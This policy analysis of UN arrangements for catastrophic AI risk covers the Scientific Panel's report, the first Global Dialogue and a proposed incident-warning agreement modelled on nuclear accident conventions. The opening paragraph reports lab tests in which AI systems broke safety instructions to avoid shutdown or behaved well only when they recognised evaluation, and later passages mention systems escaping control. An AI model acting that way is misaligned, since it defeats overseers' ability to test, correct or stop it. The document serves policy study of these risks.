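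The Panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking and that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some can also recognise when they are being tested, so a system might behave well during an evaluation and differently afterwards. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, and the Panel thought this could speed up progress and make future systems harder to control.

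It also warned that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries could enable "authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. The warning comes closer to describing the danger of a government using AI to escape all checks on its power than any definition in the Global Risk Report.

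The Panel did not estimate how likely any of these catastrophes is. Much of its evidence on loss of control comes from experiments, which show that systems can behave dangerously but not how often they would do so in ordinary use. The Panel could not consider the break-in at Hugging Face because it happened in the month the report was published. In *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or through malicious users.

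The General Assembly also barred the Panel from studying military AI, so the Panel left out autonomous weapons and any military use of AI in chemical or biological warfare. By contrast, the only chapter on AI in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) is about its role in military decisions. Separating military from civilian AI is awkward in practice, because an army, a criminal and a company's security team can all use a system that finds flaws in software.

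Despite the limits of its mandate, the Panel gave governments a reason to act early. It described an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions but may get it only when it is too late to act. According to UN News (2026), Guterres told governments at the launch, "do not wait". He had made a similar argument about extreme risks in 2021 but had not applied it to AI.

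### A formal alarm

The head of the WHO can declare an international health emergency on the advice of a committee of experts, and did so eight times between 2009 and 2024. The WHO can also follow up press reports and other unofficial information and ask the government concerned to verify them. This matters because a government may want to hide an outbreak that could damage its trade or tourism.

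Governments must also warn each other about nuclear accidents. Under a convention on early notification, they must tell the IAEA and any country that could be affected about an accident whose radiation might cross a border. This applies even if a release of radiation is only likely, which makes the convention more useful for early warning than the UN's definition of a complex global shock. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It does not require them to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, though they may do so voluntarily.

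Nobody has a similar duty to inform the UN about AI. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep databases of AI incidents. These can help researchers find patterns, but they do not oblige anyone to report a new danger. The Scientific Panel noted that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.

The powers that host or regulate the leading developers have so far done little to close this gap. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 that lets developers voluntarily give the federal government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Developers do not need the government's permission to release them. The European Union plans to make providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents, but has postponed its main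 obligations for such systems by 16 months. Neither arrangement would automatically alert the UN, or a country to which a dangerous system had spread.

Poorer countries would find it particularly hard to recognise an AI emergency. eTrade for all, a UN-backed partnership on digital trade, reports in its account of the first Global Dialogue that developing countries need help testing AI and reporting incidents. Urvashi Aneja of the Digital Futures Lab, a research group in Goa, called their lack of oversight capacity one of the "least-discussed AI divides".

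The Scientific Panel could give a partial warning by publishing one of its short briefs, but it cannot investigate a company or demand information. The subjects it has suggested so far include the environment, child safety, financial markets and how well governance works. Loss of control over AI and engineered pathogens are not among them, although the list is open-ended.

### An agency that can respond

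When a disease breaks out, the WHO can send specialists and supplies and give countries technical advice. It needs the consent of the government concerned, and it depends heavily on donations. The United States, long one of its largest funders, left in January 2026, and the WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

The IAEA has more intrusive powers. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and its board can report a country to the Security Council. It also runs an emergency centre and can arrange help after an accident. Since 2022 it has kept staff at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces occupy. But no agency could cope with a nuclear war, which might destroy hospitals and transport in many countries at once.

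No single UN agency handles climate disasters, so the work falls to the agencies responsible for food, health, refugees and emergency relief, which are used to dealing with floods and droughts whatever the cause. Many victims of an AI disaster would also turn to these agencies, but none of them could help to find copies of an escaped system or persuade a developer to switch off a model.

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's secretariat, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) works on technical standards and internet access. Neither has a mandate to manage AI emergencies. In July 2026, the ITU helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members. According to Tanner and colleagues, they include several heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. These members would be useful contacts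 for a Secretary-General in an AI emergency, but the Commission has no emergency role. Its priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

### Dedicated money

Climate change has the most money of the four risks. Developing countries can apply to the Green Climate Fund, the Adaptation Fund and a newer fund for damage they can no longer prevent. At the 2024 climate talks, governments set a goal of raising at least $300 billion a year for these countries by 2035, with rich countries taking the lead. Since 2022, the World Bank has hosted the Pandemic Fund, which pays for laboratories, disease surveillance and training. IAEA members must contribute to the agency's regular budget.

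The Scientific Panel relies on donations. In the Panel's report, the secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, and said that the Panel could not have done its work without them. The IPCC also depends on voluntary contributions, so this is not unusual, but the Panel could run short of money if a few donors stopped giving.

In the Compact, governments asked Guterres for ideas on how to finance AI "capacity-building", including a possible Global Fund on AI. The money would mainly help developing countries train people and gain access to computing power. They need this help, and some of it could go towards testing systems for dangerous abilities, but it would not pay for a response to an AI emergency. *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement to the Dialogue by the South Centre, an organisation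 of developing countries, called for money and measurable progress on promises governments had already made.

### What came out of the first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a few days after the Panel released its report. Tanner and colleagues describe all 193 member states as sitting at the same table. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* more precisely reports 163 national delegations among more than 3,000 participants.

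According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, the Dialogue's mandate is to discuss international cooperation and share "best practices and lessons learned", so that AI can help with development and narrow digital divides. It was never meant to produce rules. The main result of the meeting was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which records their own view of the discussion and does not commit any government.

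The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence", including AI's promise for development and the persistent gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. The themes CADE highlights, such as human rights and child protection, also mostly concern AI's present effects.

The preparations help explain this emphasis. Participants made more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments had good reasons, since many countries have few people who can assess an advanced system, let alone build one. But governments are the only participants who could agree to a treaty, and an alarm for AI was not their priority.

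Guterres opened the meeting by calling for a global system to govern AI. His proposals included controls on autonomous weapons, a pledge on child safety, and renewable energy for all AI data centres by 2030. None of the proposals that Tanner and colleagues list is an emergency procedure.

People who discussed the meeting at a policy forum later that month disagreed about its value. Several thought the Panel's report had moved the UN's discussion of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the talks abstract and the next steps unclear, partly because the UN is about to change leadership. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, at the time of a high-level review of the Compact, but it has no mandate to meet after that.

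### Are these bodies linked to the UN's foresight and emergency work?

The Panel provides one of the five functions, scientific assessment, and the Dialogue provides none. The Dialogue could lead to the other four, as climate conferences eventually led to binding agreements, but only if governments decide they want them.

The Panel reports to the Dialogue. Its mandate gives it no formal connection with the UN Futures Lab, the Global Risk Report or the officials working on complex global shocks. Staff from UNESCO, the telecommunication union, the human rights office, the peacekeeping department and other UN bodies helped with the Panel's report. The Panel's secretariat does not list anyone from the Futures Lab, the WHO or the UN's disaster-reduction office.

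There was a small sign of a connection at the Dialogue, where the disaster-reduction office helped run the session on safe AI, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. That office also co-produced the 2023 study of hazards that could escalate into catastrophe, so it would be a sensible partner for the Panel.

The lack of formal links causes practical problems. For example, respondents to the survey for the second Global Risk Report answered before they could read the Panel's findings. The Panel has sketched how AI might develop, from agents that handle ordinary tasks to networks of agents that improve themselves. The Futures Lab could use that sketch to write the AI scenario missing from its first report.

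### What has the older machinery achieved?

Pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons remain dangerous despite the treaties and agencies that deal with them. The world in 2024 was 1.55°C warmer than before industrialisation, according to World Meteorological Organization figures cited by the Global Challenges Foundation. COVID-19 spread around the world despite the International Health Regulations, and nine countries have nuclear weapons.

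The WHO can declare a global health emergency, but it cannot make governments act on it. It declared one over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, when it knew of fewer than 100 cases outside China. This gave governments several weeks' warning, but many took little action until March. However, the WHO also led the campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980, which no country could have done alone.

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the UN Environment Programme projected 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. Its projection has since fallen to about 2.8°C under the policies in place in 2025. Much of the drop is due to cheaper solar panels and batteries, which the Agreement may have encouraged governments to support. Warming of 2.8°C would still be very dangerous.

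Nuclear inspections have probably achieved more. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Inspectors later helped confirm that South Africa had dismantled its small arsenal, giving other countries a reason to believe it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only one reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, since American security guarantees also persuaded allies not to build their own. A determined government can still defeat the system, as North Korea did when it left the treaty and then tested a bomb.

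These cases suggest that arrangements of this kind work best at giving countries information they can trust, and are much weaker at making a powerful government accept sacrifices. An AI alarm could therefore be worth having even if the UN could not shut down an AI system, because other governments could at least protect their own networks and hospitals.

### General crisis machinery or an AI body?

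The UN could fill the gaps by preparing its general crisis machinery for AI, the approach behind Guterres's Emergency Platform. This would avoid creating another institution, and most of the harm from AI would fall on sectors that already have agencies. It would also be quicker than setting up a new agency. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and its inspections of treaty members began only in the 1970s. The Scientific Panel cites a study in which the length of some software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months.

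The alternative is an AI agency that could raise its own alarm and carry out inspections. In 2023, Guterres expressed interest in a body modelled on the IAEA. His High-level Advisory Body on AI considered an agency the following year and did not recommend creating one immediately, but it thought a stronger institution might become necessary if the risks grew more serious. Supporters can point out that general crisis procedures tend to start only after harm is visible, and that generalists would struggle to judge whether a developer had regained control of a system.

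Inspecting AI would be harder than inspecting nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a container, but anyone with access to a model's files can copy them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls checking that AI systems work as intended an "open challenge". But training the most capable systems takes enormous data centres and specialised chips, and single companies dominate several stages of chip production. An agency could track data centres and chips much more easily than every copy of a model.

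Politics may be a greater obstacle than technology. An AI agency would need the cooperation of the United States and China, which have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The United States has recently left the WHO and the Paris Agreement, and its executive order on AI avoids compulsory licensing. China is building a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish. If each power prefers institutions it can lead, a UN agency with real authority is unlikely soon.

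The two approaches can be combined, and the part of an AI body that the UN needs most is a warning system. Governments could adopt a short agreement, based on the nuclear accident convention, to warn one another and the UN when an AI system escapes control and might affect another country. A small technical team could receive and check the warnings, while the WHO and other existing agencies dealt with the consequences. Governments would not have to let inspectors into their companies or agree on whether AI could cause human extinction.

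Such an agreement would work only if governments also required developers to report serious incidents to them. A government might still keep a warning secret to protect its leading company, but a duty to report would make that harder to justify, and the UN could accept information from other sources, as the WHO does. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes using the Dialogue to produce a step-by-step plan for governing AI. A warning system could be an early step, and governments could start discussing it in New York in May 2027 rather than waiting for an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl.
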